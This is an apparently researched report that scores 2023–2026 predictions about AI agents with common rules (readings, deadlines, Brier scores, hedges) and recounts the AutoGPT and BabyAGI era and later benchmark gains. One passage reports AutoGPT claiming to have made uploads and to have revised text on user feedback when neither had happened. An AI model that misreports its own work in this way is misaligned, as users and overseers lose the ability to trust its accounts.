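# Were the optimists about AI agents any more accurate than the skeptics? Predictions of 2023 to 2025, scored by the same rules

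## What did each side predict about AI agents, and why score them together?

A language-model agent is a system in which a language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, uses tools to pursue a goal, choosing and taking a series of actions with little human direction between steps. Between 2023 and 2025, executives, investors and commentators predicted that these agents would soon act as an early form of general intelligence, join the workforce and replace software engineers. Skeptics replied that agents would stay unreliable for years, or that language models could never support them. Many of the deadlines have now passed, so both sides' predictions can be checked against events by the same rules.

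### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot can tell a traveller who wants to change her flight what the airline's rules are and where to click on its website. An agent with access to the booking system can handle the request for her. In one case from *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the traveller holds a basic economy ticket. The agent asks her for the details it lacks and looks up her reservation with a tool, a function the model can call to read or alter the airline's database. It checks the written policy, which forbids changes to such tickets, so it declines and offers to cancel the ticket and book a new flight instead. If she accepts, it searches for flights, cancels the old reservation and enters the new one. The model picks each step after reading the result of the last, rather than following a sequence that a programmer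 wrote in advance. A mistake at the wrong moment can leave the traveller with no ticket.

This freedom to pick the next step is what separates agents from "workflows" in Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. In a workflow, a programmer sets the sequence of steps and the language model only carries them out. An agent is often just a model that calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it finishes or reaches a set limit. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced a product with its own virtual computer, including a browser, for requests such as planning a breakfast for four and buying the ingredients. The user must still approve a purchase before the agent makes it.

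People define "agent" differently. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, a commentary with the same title as the guide, complained that most people who talk about agents assume everyone else shares their definition. Definitions still differed nearly two years later. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) counts any component that takes a prompt and returns a response as an agent, with or without tools. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, requires a system to keep a memory between interactions, plan several steps, use outside tools, and act without a person approving each step. A prediction that agents will be everywhere by some date could come true years earlier under the first definition than under the second.

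### The claims and the replies

The optimistic claims came in three waves. The first came in spring 2023, when programmers released AutoGPT, BabyAGI and similar open-source programs, which ran a language model in a loop on whatever goal the user typed in. Enthusiasts saw them as the beginnings of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the range of human intellect.

In the second wave of predictions, 2025 was to be the "year of agents". OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote in *Reflections* that agents might "join the workforce" that year. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called them "the new digital workforce" (Fortune, 2025). *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport, collects others from the same months. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, expected ChatGPT to start doing things in the real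 world, such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars.

The third wave, which overlapped with the second, was about programming. Start-ups marketed agents as AI software engineers, and executives predicted that AI would soon write nearly all code or take over engineers' jobs.

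The best-known reply came from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, Marcus (2025) repeats his forecast from January 1 of that year that companies would hype agents endlessly and that the agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". He reasons partly that a task with more steps has more chances for error. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are never repaired, a twenty-step task succeeds about 36% of the time. Much of the dispute is about repair, since an agent that notices a failed step can try again. Anthropic warns of compounding errors and recommends that agents check their progress against real results at every step. Marcus also holds that nobody can build reliable agents without first solving hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently.

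Other replies conceded more. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke of "overpredictions" in the industry and, in remarks that Newport quotes, proposed "the Decade of the Agent" instead of the year. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, think that capabilities may keep advancing quickly while the effects on society arrive slowly, because the obstacle lies outside the technology.

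### Why a list of one side's failures proves little

Lists of skeptics' failed predictions are common, but readers can't judge from them alone whom to believe. Suppose a skeptic made claims on ten questions and got four wrong. An article that lists those four errors makes him look like a poor guide, even if the optimists got seven of the same questions wrong. He would be the worse guide only if they made fewer errors than he did. To judge his error rate, readers need a comparison class, which is a second set of claims scored by the same rules.

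The error counts in this example add up to eleven on ten questions, so both sides must have been wrong on at least one. The counts would add up to ten if every skeptical claim simply denied an optimistic one, because each error on one side would then be a success on the other. But public claims are rarely exact opposites. If an optimist expects agents to do a certain job by 2025, a skeptic rules it out before 2035, and agents start doing it in 2029, both are wrong. Both can also be right, as when one predicts that companies will release agents and the other predicts that the agents will be unreliable. The optimists' claims therefore have to be scored too, because subtracting the skeptics' accuracy from 100% doesn't give the optimists' accuracy.

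### Being right and being as sure as one should be

Accuracy is how often a forecaster's claims come true. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches that frequency, so about 80% of the claims that a well-calibrated forecaster gives an 80% chance should come true. One forecaster can be more accurate than another but worse calibrated. Suppose Ada makes ten claims, gives each a 60% chance, and six come true. Ben makes ten claims, gives each a 99% chance, and eight come true. Ben is more accurate, but Ada is better calibrated because her claims came true as often as she predicted. Ben's confidence implied one failure in a hundred, and he had two in ten.

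The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Ada scores 0.24 and Ben about 0.20. Ben would have scored 0.16 if he had said 80% each time, so his overconfidence added roughly 0.04 to his score. He still beats Ada, but perhaps only because he chose easier questions, which is another reason to compare people on the same questions.

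Most public claims about agents came without a stated probability. Altman wrote that OpenAI believed "we may see" agents join the workforce in 2025, and "may" could mean 20% or 70%. Such a claim can be scored for accuracy once its meaning is settled, but a proper test of calibration requires stated probabilities.

### Capability, reliability and economic effect

A claim about agents can be true at three levels. Capability means that an agent can do the task at least once. Reliability means that it does the task dependably in ordinary use. Economic effect means that agents change output or employment. For example, an agent that rebooks one flight in a demonstration has the capability. It is reliable if the airline can let it serve ten thousand customers unsupervised, and it has an economic effect if the airline then handles more customers or employs fewer staff.

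Yao and colleagues devised a way to measure the gap between capability and reliability. Programmers already had a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Yao and colleagues added pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. There are 45 ways to pick two of those trials, of which 44 include at least one success and 28 include two. The agent therefore scores 98% on pass@2 and 62% on pass^2. Pass@k suits programming problems where one working solution is enough, while pass^k suits tasks like handling refunds, where the agent needs to succeed every time.

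In the 2024 tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt. It had about a 25% chance of completing a task in all of eight attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it and the attempts independent, that chance would have been 2%. GPT-4o evidently completed some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever, so an optimist and a skeptic could both describe it truthfully and still disagree.

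Those scores are now old, but a newer study followed the gap across later models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made tools fail on purpose. One benchmark was GAIA, a set of research and file-handling tasks for general assistants. The other was τ-bench, from which they kept 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. The models became substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Some components of reliability improved more than the total, such as how closely the agents' stated confidence matched their success rates, which rose noticeably. The agents remained inconsistent from run to run.

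This is good evidence that the two levels can change at different speeds. It is weaker evidence about agents in general, because Rabanser and colleagues used one software set-up per benchmark and note that another might produce different results. Two of the co-authors, Narayanan and Kapoor, also have a public position in this debate.

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output, but unacceptable when it works unattended. So a coding agent can be widely adopted even if it is no more reliable than an agent that would be unacceptable for handling refunds unsupervised.

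AI as Normal Technology describes further stages between a reliable agent and an economic effect. Developers build a model, then turn it into a product. Users learn to work with the product, and organisations and laws adapt, often slowly and through collective decisions. A forecaster can be right about the technology and wrong about its social effects, as the newsletter's example of Daniel Kokotajlo suggests. In 2021 he published a forecast of AI up to 2026, and he later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but judge that those about social effects did not even point in the right direction overall. Although they are his opponents in the debate, they report that he conceded the second point.

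Much of the disagreement over agents comes from confusing claims about capability, reliability and economic effect. Altman's January 2025 prediction that agents may "materially change the output of companies" is about economic effect, while Marcus's forecast of the same month is about reliability. A successful demonstration settles neither. Newport points out this confusion in an article by Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, who predicted job losses on a scale that many people do not yet realise. Part of Khan's evidence for this employment forecast was about capability. Someone had told him that agents were "capable" of replacing 80% of the staff in a call centre. Skeptics make the opposite mistake when they treat a botched task as proof that agents cannot do it at all.

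### Labels for claims, and two hypotheses

This report calls a claim optimistic if it says agents will do something by a certain date, and skeptical if it says they will not or cannot. The same person may make both kinds of claim. Marcus expects agents to eventually be among the greatest time-savers in human history, but doubts that language models will be their foundation. Karpathy's remark is skeptical about agents over a year and optimistic about them over a decade. Many readers consider Narayanan and Kapoor skeptics, but they reject the label in AI as Normal Technology and compare AI to electricity.

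An optimist in this sense may also expect a bad outcome. Tawil's *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorts commentators by how large and rapid an effect on work they expect and by whether they expect workers to gain. It places Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, among "the alarmed" and the investor Marc Andreessen among "the excited". Both groups expect a large, rapid effect, but the alarmed expect it to be bad for workers.

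We can test two hypotheses. The first is that one camp, optimists or skeptics, was better calibrated, meaning its confidence matched events more closely. The second is that both camps erred mainly on timing. Optimists tended to name dates too early, and skeptics ruled out, for years or for good, things that soon happened. Both could be true, since two people can misjudge the same date while one of them is less sure of it.

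The timing hypothesis is the easier of the two to accept too quickly. A missed prediction may come true in 2030 or never, so calling it "early" now assumes the answer. Only claims that have since come true late, or that later events have overturned, support the hypothesis. It is weaker if many optimistic claims remain unfulfilled long after their dates, or if what eventually happened was different in kind from what anyone predicted.

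## How can loose public claims from both sides be scored by one set of rules?

People can judge the same forecaster and reach very different results. The inventor Ray Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions as right, or 86%. The programmer Dan Luu checked the Wikipedia list behind that figure and put the accuracy at 7%. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) had volunteers rate 172 predictions from one of Kurzweil's books on a five-point scale from true to false. One group chose "true" or "weakly true" in 42% of its ratings, and a second group did so in 30%. A commenter on the results suggested that readers disagree with Kurzweil partly because some people take "X is Y" to mean that X is always Y, while others take it to mean that X is Y at least once.

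A scorer who picks a new reading for each claim can make either the optimists or the skeptics look good. To prevent this, the scorer needs to follow the same steps for both.

### From the original words to a deadline

The scorer begins with the speaker's exact words and their date, taken from the original wherever possible, because summaries often leave out important parts. A Reddit user's list of failed predictions by Ed Zitron, a prominent AI skeptic, included one that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Luu points out in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and OpenAI did raise the money.

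The next step is to separate predictions from plans. Armstrong and Sotala's classification of AI predictions treats a plan as a conditional claim that it will succeed if someone carries it out. A company that says it is building agents has announced a plan but has not forecast when it will work. *2025 in AI predictions*, by Jessica Taylor, records a 2025 remark by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that contains both a plan and a forecast. He said that Meta was working on coding agents, which is a plan, and then guessed that AI would write most of the code for those efforts within 12 to 18 months, which is the only part that gets a score.

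The rules must also exclude truisms. Luu did not score Zitron's either/or claim, because a company that spends more than it earns must raise money or fail. Such claims can hide errors in an average Brier score. Someone who is certain of one claim and wrong scores 1, the worst possible result. If he adds 99 truisms with the same certainty, his average falls to 0.01, although he is no better at forecasting.

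The scorer then writes down the least and most demanding readings that the claim's words and context allow, called the narrow and broad readings. If a skeptic says that agents will be unreliable, the narrow reading might be that they fail often in some ordinary uses, and the broad reading that they fail often in nearly all of them. Both readings must come from what the speaker said and knew at the time, not from what happened later. Closely linked statements count as one claim. A commenter on Armstrong's results observed that someone could make a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, and nearly all would come true or fail together.

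Deadlines need the same care. Under the instructions to volunteers in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a prediction of a pandemic "in 2018" would be false or weakly false because the date is specific, while a prediction of one "around 2018" would be true or weakly true. When a speaker gives a range of dates, the scorer uses the one that is easiest to meet for the narrow reading, so Zuckerberg gets the full 18 months. Under the broad reading, he gets 12.

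Some speakers make scoring easier by dating their predictions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) reviewed predictions he had published a year earlier, with dates running to 2050, and promised to do so every year. According to Luu, Zitron wrote that attaching dates to predictions wasn't very useful, and afterwards made fewer dated claims. If an optimist says only that agents will do something "soon", the claim is too vague to score. If a skeptic says they never will, the claim can be proved wrong but not right, so the best score it can get is "still standing without a deadline".

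### Evidence, verdict and delay

Before giving a verdict, the scorer names the evidence that would settle the claim, because otherwise it is easy to pick a figure that suits the conclusion. In 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and cited a fall in Facebook's users, apparently from an outside firm's estimate. Luu thinks such estimates are too inaccurate for this purpose and looked instead at Meta's accounts, which show that revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025. Revenue and profit are better evidence of whether a company is dying than an estimate of one product's users.

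The scorer can mark a claim from either side as not yet due or too vague to score. Otherwise, an optimist's claim is marked as met on time, met late, partly met or not met so far, and a skeptic's claim as held to its deadline, overturned or still standing without a deadline. The scorer gives each claim a verdict at three levels (capability, reliability and economic effect), but only the level the speaker was talking about counts for or against them.

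Finally, the scorer records the delay ratio, which is the time from claim to fulfilment divided by the time the claim allowed. If someone predicts in January 2024 that agents will do a task by January 2025, and agents first do it in January 2026, the ratio is 2. An unmet claim has only a minimum ratio, which grows every month and is not evidence that the event will eventually happen. Skeptics' claims get a dash because they contain nothing to fulfil.

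### How much a "may" is worth

Altman hedged his prediction about the workforce with "we believe" and "may". *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, David Wark's study for the CIA, lists both among the verb forms that express probability indirectly. Wark's survey found that respondents generally agreed on what "probable" means but often disagreed about other expressions. Jon Minton describes a similar pattern in how 5,174 people interpreted 19 phrases. Nearly everyone took "about even" to mean 50%, but "may happen", "might happen" and "could happen" fell in a middle range where readers differed widely. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, had urged intelligence analysts to use a few such expressions consistently, but executives and commentators follow no such convention.

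The scorer judges accuracy by whether the predicted event happened, ignoring hedges such as "may". Otherwise, a prediction that something "may" happen could never be wrong, since an event that did not happen might still have been possible. This rule is hard on cautious speakers, who promised less, so a column in the score table shows which predictions were hedged.

For calibration the hedge needs a number. Because the Brier score squares errors, the choice of number matters a great deal:

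| "May" coded as | Score if the event does not happen | Score if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |

When a predicted event doesn't happen, the Brier penalty is more than five times as large for a 70% forecast as for a 30% forecast. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. The scorer therefore has to assign each hedging word, such as "may", one probability and use it for every claim from both camps. Otherwise the same word could count as 30% after a miss and 70% after a hit.

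Zuckerberg's "I would guess" is stronger than "may". Someone who guesses that a thing will happen presumably thinks it at least as likely as not, so the scorer drops 30% and uses the other two values. "Probably" counts as 70%. Skeptics hedge too. Marcus predicted in 2025 that no single system would solve more than four tasks on a certain list by the end of the year, and added that he "wouldn't be shocked" if none were reliably solved. The first claim is unhedged. The second is scored separately, with the same three values as "may", because its hedge is about as weak.

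Scoring "may" at three guessed probabilities shows whether a conclusion depends on the guess. If one camp looks better calibrated at 30% and worse at 70%, its hedged claims can't settle which camp was better calibrated. The three guesses don't add up to a measurement, and it is fair to object that any number for "may" is invented. A declassified CIA paper takes this view of "possible" and proposes reserving the word for cases where nobody can assign numerical odds.

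### Stating the opposite

Even with fixed readings, a sympathetic scorer may be too generous. Marcus asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, to review seven predictions for 2024 that Marcus had counted as correct. To check them, Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version described the year better.

Habryka gave full credit to two of Marcus's predictions: that AI companies would fight price wars, and that nobody would find a robust solution to hallucinations. The prediction that AI companies would have little lasting protection from competitors earned 0.8 of a point. Marcus had expected 7 to 10 models at the level of GPT-4, but Habryka counted more than 20 and gave him 0.35. A prediction of modest profits, split among 7 to 10 companies, earned 0.1.

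Marcus's last two predictions earned no points. One was "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)", but Habryka thought that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were the biggest advance in years. The other was "modest lasting corporate adoption", but Habryka considered AI's adoption among the fastest of any technology in American history. The total was 3.25 out of 7, though Habryka thought that 4 was also defensible and 5 barely so.

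One reader replied that he hadn't expected to side with Marcus but did on almost every prediction. He noted that GPT-5 had not appeared in 2024, although people had talked as if it were months away, and he wasn't convinced that companies' many efforts to make AI useful would last. Marcus also objected, saying that he had named GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick when practically everyone thought it was imminent, and that proofs of concept are not adoption. Another commenter found a January 2024 forecast that gave GPT-5 a 76% chance of appearing before January 2025, which supports Marcus's claim that he went against expectations.

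If Marcus gets full marks for those two predictions, his total rises from 3.25 to 5.25, or from 46% to 75%. Much of that difference comes from wording, because nobody disputed that GPT-5 had failed to appear or that companies were trying out AI. Marcus was right if he meant only that there would be no successful GPT-5, but if he meant to rule out any massive advance, Habryka has a strong case that he was wrong. Scoring both readings records this disagreement, which a single mark would hide.

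The test works only if the opposite simply denies the claim. Habryka's opposite of modest adoption was adoption either close to zero or among the fastest ever, so brisk but unremarkable growth fits neither the claim nor its opposite. The scorer also has to remove hedges before stating the opposite. The opposite of Altman's "agents may join the workforce" is "agents cannot possibly join the workforce", which hardly any outcome would favour, so Altman would almost always win. Without the hedge, the choice is between agents joining the workforce in 2025 and not joining it, and optimists face the same test as Marcus. If a claim and its opposite fit events equally well, the claim is too vague to score.

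### Half of white-collar jobs in six months

In March 2025 a Chinese start-up released Manus, a general-purpose agent. Taylor's list includes a response from the X account @kimmonismus, which predicted that with six more months to become faster, more reliable and more intelligent, Manus "will replace 50% of all white collar jobs". This is an unhedged prediction rather than an aspiration.

The six months end in September 2025. On the broad reading, the claim predicts that employers will have replaced half of their white-collar workers with the agent by then. On the narrow reading, it predicts only that Manus or a similar agent will be good enough by then to take over half of those jobs if employers want it to. On either reading, the prediction fails if agents improve too slowly to meet the deadline, because the speaker claimed that six months would be enough.

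Employment figures would settle the broad reading, because they would clearly show the loss of half of all office jobs. Taylor marked the claim false. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, was still saying that white-collar jobs had another 12 to 18 months left, according to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). His remark is indirect evidence that the loss had not yet happened, since he expects it and had no obvious reason to overlook it.

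The narrow reading needs tests of whole jobs, which are much harder to run than tests of single tasks. Suleyman's forecast also counts against this reading, as does the finding by Rabanser and colleagues that agents built on models released as late as mid-2026 still gave inconsistent results from run to run. The researchers did not test every kind of office work, but agents this inconsistent are unlikely to be ready to take over half of it.

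The claim is too vague to score at the level of capability, because the account did not specify which jobs, or how much of each job an agent would have to do. It has not been met so far at the levels of reliability and economic effect. The opposite claim, that Manus would replace fewer than half of white-collar jobs in the time allowed, describes events far better. The original claim allowed 6 months, and 19 had passed by October 2026, so the delay ratio was already above 3.

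### A puzzle that was supposed to stay hard

Taylor's own 2023 claim was skeptical. In her puzzle, a language model has to write a sequence of 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. One answer is "cat cat dog dog sun sun sun sky sky sky" followed by ten different words. She wrote that she wouldn't be surprised if a model solved this exact prompt by 2025, but that "probably something nearby that's easy for humans won't be solved".

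Taylor allowed for a solution to the original puzzle, so finding one can't refute this claim. The score depends on what "nearby" means. If it covers any task that people find easy, a single failure on any of them would make her right. A fair limit is to change only the length of the sequence or the number of repetitions. Read narrowly, the claim means that the best models at the end of 2025 would still fail on at least one such variant, and read broadly, that they would fail on most.

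A good test of the claim would be to run a batch of variants several times on the best models of December 2025 and check the answers with a short program. Taylor's list has no such results, only her verdict that the claim was false and that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. Her verdict deserves some weight because she was judging her own claim false, when a single unsolved variant would have been enough to support it. If no variant stayed unsolved, the claim is false on both readings.

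That verdict concerns capability. Taylor's claim is too vague to score for reliability because she gave no success rate that would count as solving a puzzle. She made no claim about economic effects. If "probably" is coded as 70%, her miss gets a penalty of 0.49. The unhedged claim about Manus gets a penalty of 1 if "will" means 100%, which is how the typical respondent in Minton's data read "will happen", and 0.81 if it means 90%.

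The score table has one row for each claim, with the same seven columns for both camps:

| Speaker | Date | Deadline | Hedge | Narrow verdict | Broad verdict | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| @kimmonismus (Manus) | March 2025 | September 2025 | none | not met so far | not met so far | above 3, still open |
| Taylor (word puzzle) | 2023 | end of 2025 | "probably" | overturned | overturned | – |

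## Were AutoGPT and BabyAGI early forms of general intelligence?

AutoGPT and BabyAGI, the programs behind the first wave of claims, came out on March 30 and April 2, 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Some writers took them for an early form of general intelligence, while others thought only that their design would matter once models improved. The first group was wrong, and the second group's prediction has held up much better, though not in its strongest form.

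### A to-do list with a model attached

AutoGPT and BabyAGI simply sent prompts to existing models in an endless loop, according to Latent Space's April 2023 essay *The Anatomy of Autonomy*.

The venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima based BabyAGI on his own working day. He told Fast Company Middle East, in *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, that he starts with the first item on his to-do list, adds tasks as he goes and reorders the list at night. The published version had 105 lines of code. The user typed in an objective and a first task. The program sent the task to the model, along with relevant results from earlier tasks, and stored the answer in a database. It needed the database because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and retains nothing between calls. The program then used a second prompt, containing the objective, the latest result and the current list, to generate new tasks,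 and a third to put the list in order of priority. It then took the top task and repeated the process.

Nakajima's original BabyAGI could only write text, not act on its answers. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that other developers soon built versions that could act on the internet.

From the start, AutoGPT, by the game developer Toran Bruce Richards, could search the web, run code, save files and launch further agents. Chen's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an essay for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, describes each pass through the loop. The model received the goal, a list of commands and as much of the history as would fit. It replied with its reasoning and one command. In a further prompt, AutoGPT asked the model whether that action was good or bad, and why. By default, AutoGPT also asked the user to approve each step.

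### Forty-five minutes for a three-page website

Avram Piltch tried both programs for Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*. In his most successful session, he asked AutoGPT to build a website for a web design company he had invented. The site needed a home page, a contact page and a privacy policy stating that the company collects no user data. He also told the program to stop when it finished, because he wasn't sure it would stop on its own.

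AutoGPT first proposed looking at competitors' websites for inspiration. After about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, it had produced the three files. The home page described a team of experienced developers who did not exist. The privacy policy allowed the company to collect names, addresses and browsing behaviour, the opposite of what Piltch had asked for.

AutoGPT then turned to uploading the pages to a web server. Piltch had given it no password, and as far as he knew it had no tool for uploading files. It uploaded nothing, but the model's next message included a plan to focus on "our successes with FTP(S) transfer". The program fed earlier messages back to the model, so the next step could build on an error like this. In another session, AutoGPT generated a plan to test a tutorial on a sample group of users. About ten seconds later, its output described the text as revised in response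 to their feedback, though there were no users and the text had barely changed.

The built-in criticism could not fix this, because the same model wrote it without outside evidence. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* noted in spring 2023 that agents could imagine a step and get stuck because they received little external feedback.

BabyAGI failed differently. Piltch asked it for five Windows guides. It listed five, wrote the first, then replaced the list and started over, sometimes on a topic it had already covered. He thought it would have continued until his OpenAI credit ran out. Each call cost a fraction of a cent, but the loop had no stopping condition. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk of such programs. Another developer, Sully Omar, asked an agent to research the market for waterproof shoes, and the agent began researching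 shoelaces.

Piltch admitted that he had given AutoGPT few details about the company, and one of his readers objected that a user could also type comments at each approval prompt. Those points reasonably explain a bland home page, but not a privacy policy that contradicted a direct instruction.

### What people said at the time

Dataconomy made the boldest claim, in an article that called BabyAGI "a marvel of autonomous artificial general intelligence". The article also quoted a July 2023 post by Nakajima, who reported that BabyAGI had learned to call itself as a tool and then kept starting new copies, none of which finished the task. KDnuggets subtitled *Baby AGI* (2023) "The Birth of a Fully Autonomous AI", which is a claim about independence rather than general intelligence.

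Most other enthusiasts made weaker claims. Mark Sullivan, who wrote the Fast Company article, thought autonomous agents suggested "an important step toward artificial general intelligence", but said that BabyAGI was not itself generally intelligent. A friend of Nakajima's came up with the name, half as a joke. Nakajima called the program an "autonomous AI agent that contains an AI task manager".

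A Latent Space essay announced that "the fifth killer app is here, and it is Autonomous Agents", after four others that included ChatGPT-style assistants and image generators. But the essay compared agents in 2023 to self-driving cars in about 2015. It predicted that people would hand over control in stages over the next decade, and said that reliable planning would probably require better models.

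Sequoia Capital reported one opinion that autonomous agents might be a lasting change that offered "a glimmer" of AGI, and another that they might be a passing moment among many experiments. It did not choose between them.

Several people were cautious from the beginning. Kahn wrote on April 15 that BabyAGI was "definitely not AGI". Jim Fan, an AI scientist at Nvidia, called AutoGPT "a fun experiment" and "nothing more" in a post quoted by VentureBeat, and added that people had cherry-picked most of the impressive demonstrations. Piltch found no practical use that either program handled well. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* described general-purpose agents as having little capacity for specific tasks beyond making lists.

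Writers who were cautious about the programs were often optimistic about the idea. Piltch expected both programs to become more useful "very quickly". Chen compared agents to toddlers at the wheel of real cars, crashing into most obstacles, but thought they would be a major advance once they worked reliably. He wrote that GPT-4 was not quite good enough and added, "maybe the next generation of models?"

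### A hundred thousand stars

On April 21, 2023, less than a month after its release, AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. BabyAGI had about 12,000. Sequoia Capital noted that AutoGPT had more stars than some of the most widely used software, including the programming language Go.

People can bookmark a program on GitHub by starring it, which takes one click and doesn't require installing it. The star remains if they try the program once and give up. So the figures show how many people found AutoGPT interesting, but not how many used it. AgentGPT, a similar agent that ran in a web browser, had more than 280,000 users after nine days, according to its founders. That figure is closer to a measure of use, but it doesn't show how many people came back or finished a task.

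Timothy B. Lee writes in *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (Understanding AI, 2025) that most people had abandoned AutoGPT and BabyAGI by the end of 2023. Their GitHub stars therefore don't support either claim about the programs.

### How agents built on GPT-4 scored

Researchers soon had better evidence than demonstrations. *WebArena* (2023) introduced 812 tasks on working websites, including an online shop and a discussion forum, with software to check whether an agent had completed each one. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the tasks, compared with 78% for people.

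*GAIA* (2023), the set of questions for general assistants that Rabanser and colleagues later used, included a test of AutoGPT itself. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) gives these results on the private test questions:

| System | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.7% | 1.9% | 0% | 4.0% |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 15.1% | 0.6% | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 with tools chosen by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 14.6% |
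| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 91.0% |

AutoGPT's loop added one percentage point to GPT-4's score, or about three questions. It helped a little on the easiest questions and may have hurt on the medium-difficulty ones. GPT-4 did much better when a person picked its tools for each question, which suggests that AutoGPT often chose the wrong tools.

These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that the programs were general intelligence. Even if GPT-4 was already an early form of it, as an enthusiast could argue, AutoGPT added almost nothing to GPT-4.

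Better-designed agents scored higher with the same model, so the scores do not show that the loop could not be improved. FRIDAY, another GPT-4 agent, scored 24% on GAIA. *WebOperator* (2025) lists WebArena scores of 15% for one GPT-4 agent and 36% for another. *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (Yang, Yue and He, 2023) also found that AutoGPT-style agents did significantly better on simulated shopping and household tasks when a smaller, specially trained model suggested actions.

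By 2025 the scores were far higher. The best result on GAIA in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 65%, from an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. This is not strictly comparable with AutoGPT's 5%, because the later test used public questions, which a model might have seen in training, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it. On the same leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored about 50% with each of two different agent programs, so the choice between those two made almost no difference.

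### Learning to recover from mistakes

Lee traces the improvement to a change in training. Until 2024, AI companies used most of their computing power to teach models to predict the next word in existing documents, which is a form of imitation. Lee illustrates the weakness of imitation with a video game.

Around 2009 the computer scientist Stéphane Ross trained a neural network to play a racing game by copying his own driving. The car drove well for a few seconds, then drifted to the edge and fell off the track. Ross was a good player who rarely came near the edge, so the network had seen few examples of how to get back. After one small mistake it was in an unfamiliar position, where it was more likely to make another. Ross then let the network drive while he pressed the buttons he would have used to correct it. After retraining on a few laps of these corrections, the network could stay on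 the track.

Lee thinks something similar happened to AutoGPT and BabyAGI, because GPT-4 had learned little about recovering from its own small mistakes. But Ross's remedy doesn't work for language models, because they can go wrong in too many ways for people to correct each one.

Reinforcement learning automates the feedback. The model tries a problem, software or another model scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software could check. During training, the model began to write longer chains of reasoning, revisit earlier steps and try different approaches. AutoGPT needed to do the same when it reported an upload that had not happened.

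Lee also cites a 2025 study by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. In the study, models trained by imitation got worse at unfamiliar problems with more training, while models trained by reinforcement learning did almost as well on them as on familiar ones.

In early 2024, the software company StackBlitz tried to build a product that would turn a single prompt into a working app, but the models could not write accurate enough code. It tried again in the middle of that year with a new generation of models and produced Bolt.new. This is good evidence that better models mattered, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning was the reason, since Lee's argument rests partly on the two changes happening at about the same time.

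Models also took over work that the surrounding program used to do. Early systems for answering questions about a company's documents ran one search and passed the results to the model. Newer models choose their own searches, read the results and try again, sometimes dozens of times. Developers have also become more careful about memory. In Sequoia Capital's *Context Engineering Our Way to Long-Horizon Agents*, Harrison Chase, founder of the agent-software company LangChain, describes how teams record everything an agent is given at each step to find where a run went wrong.

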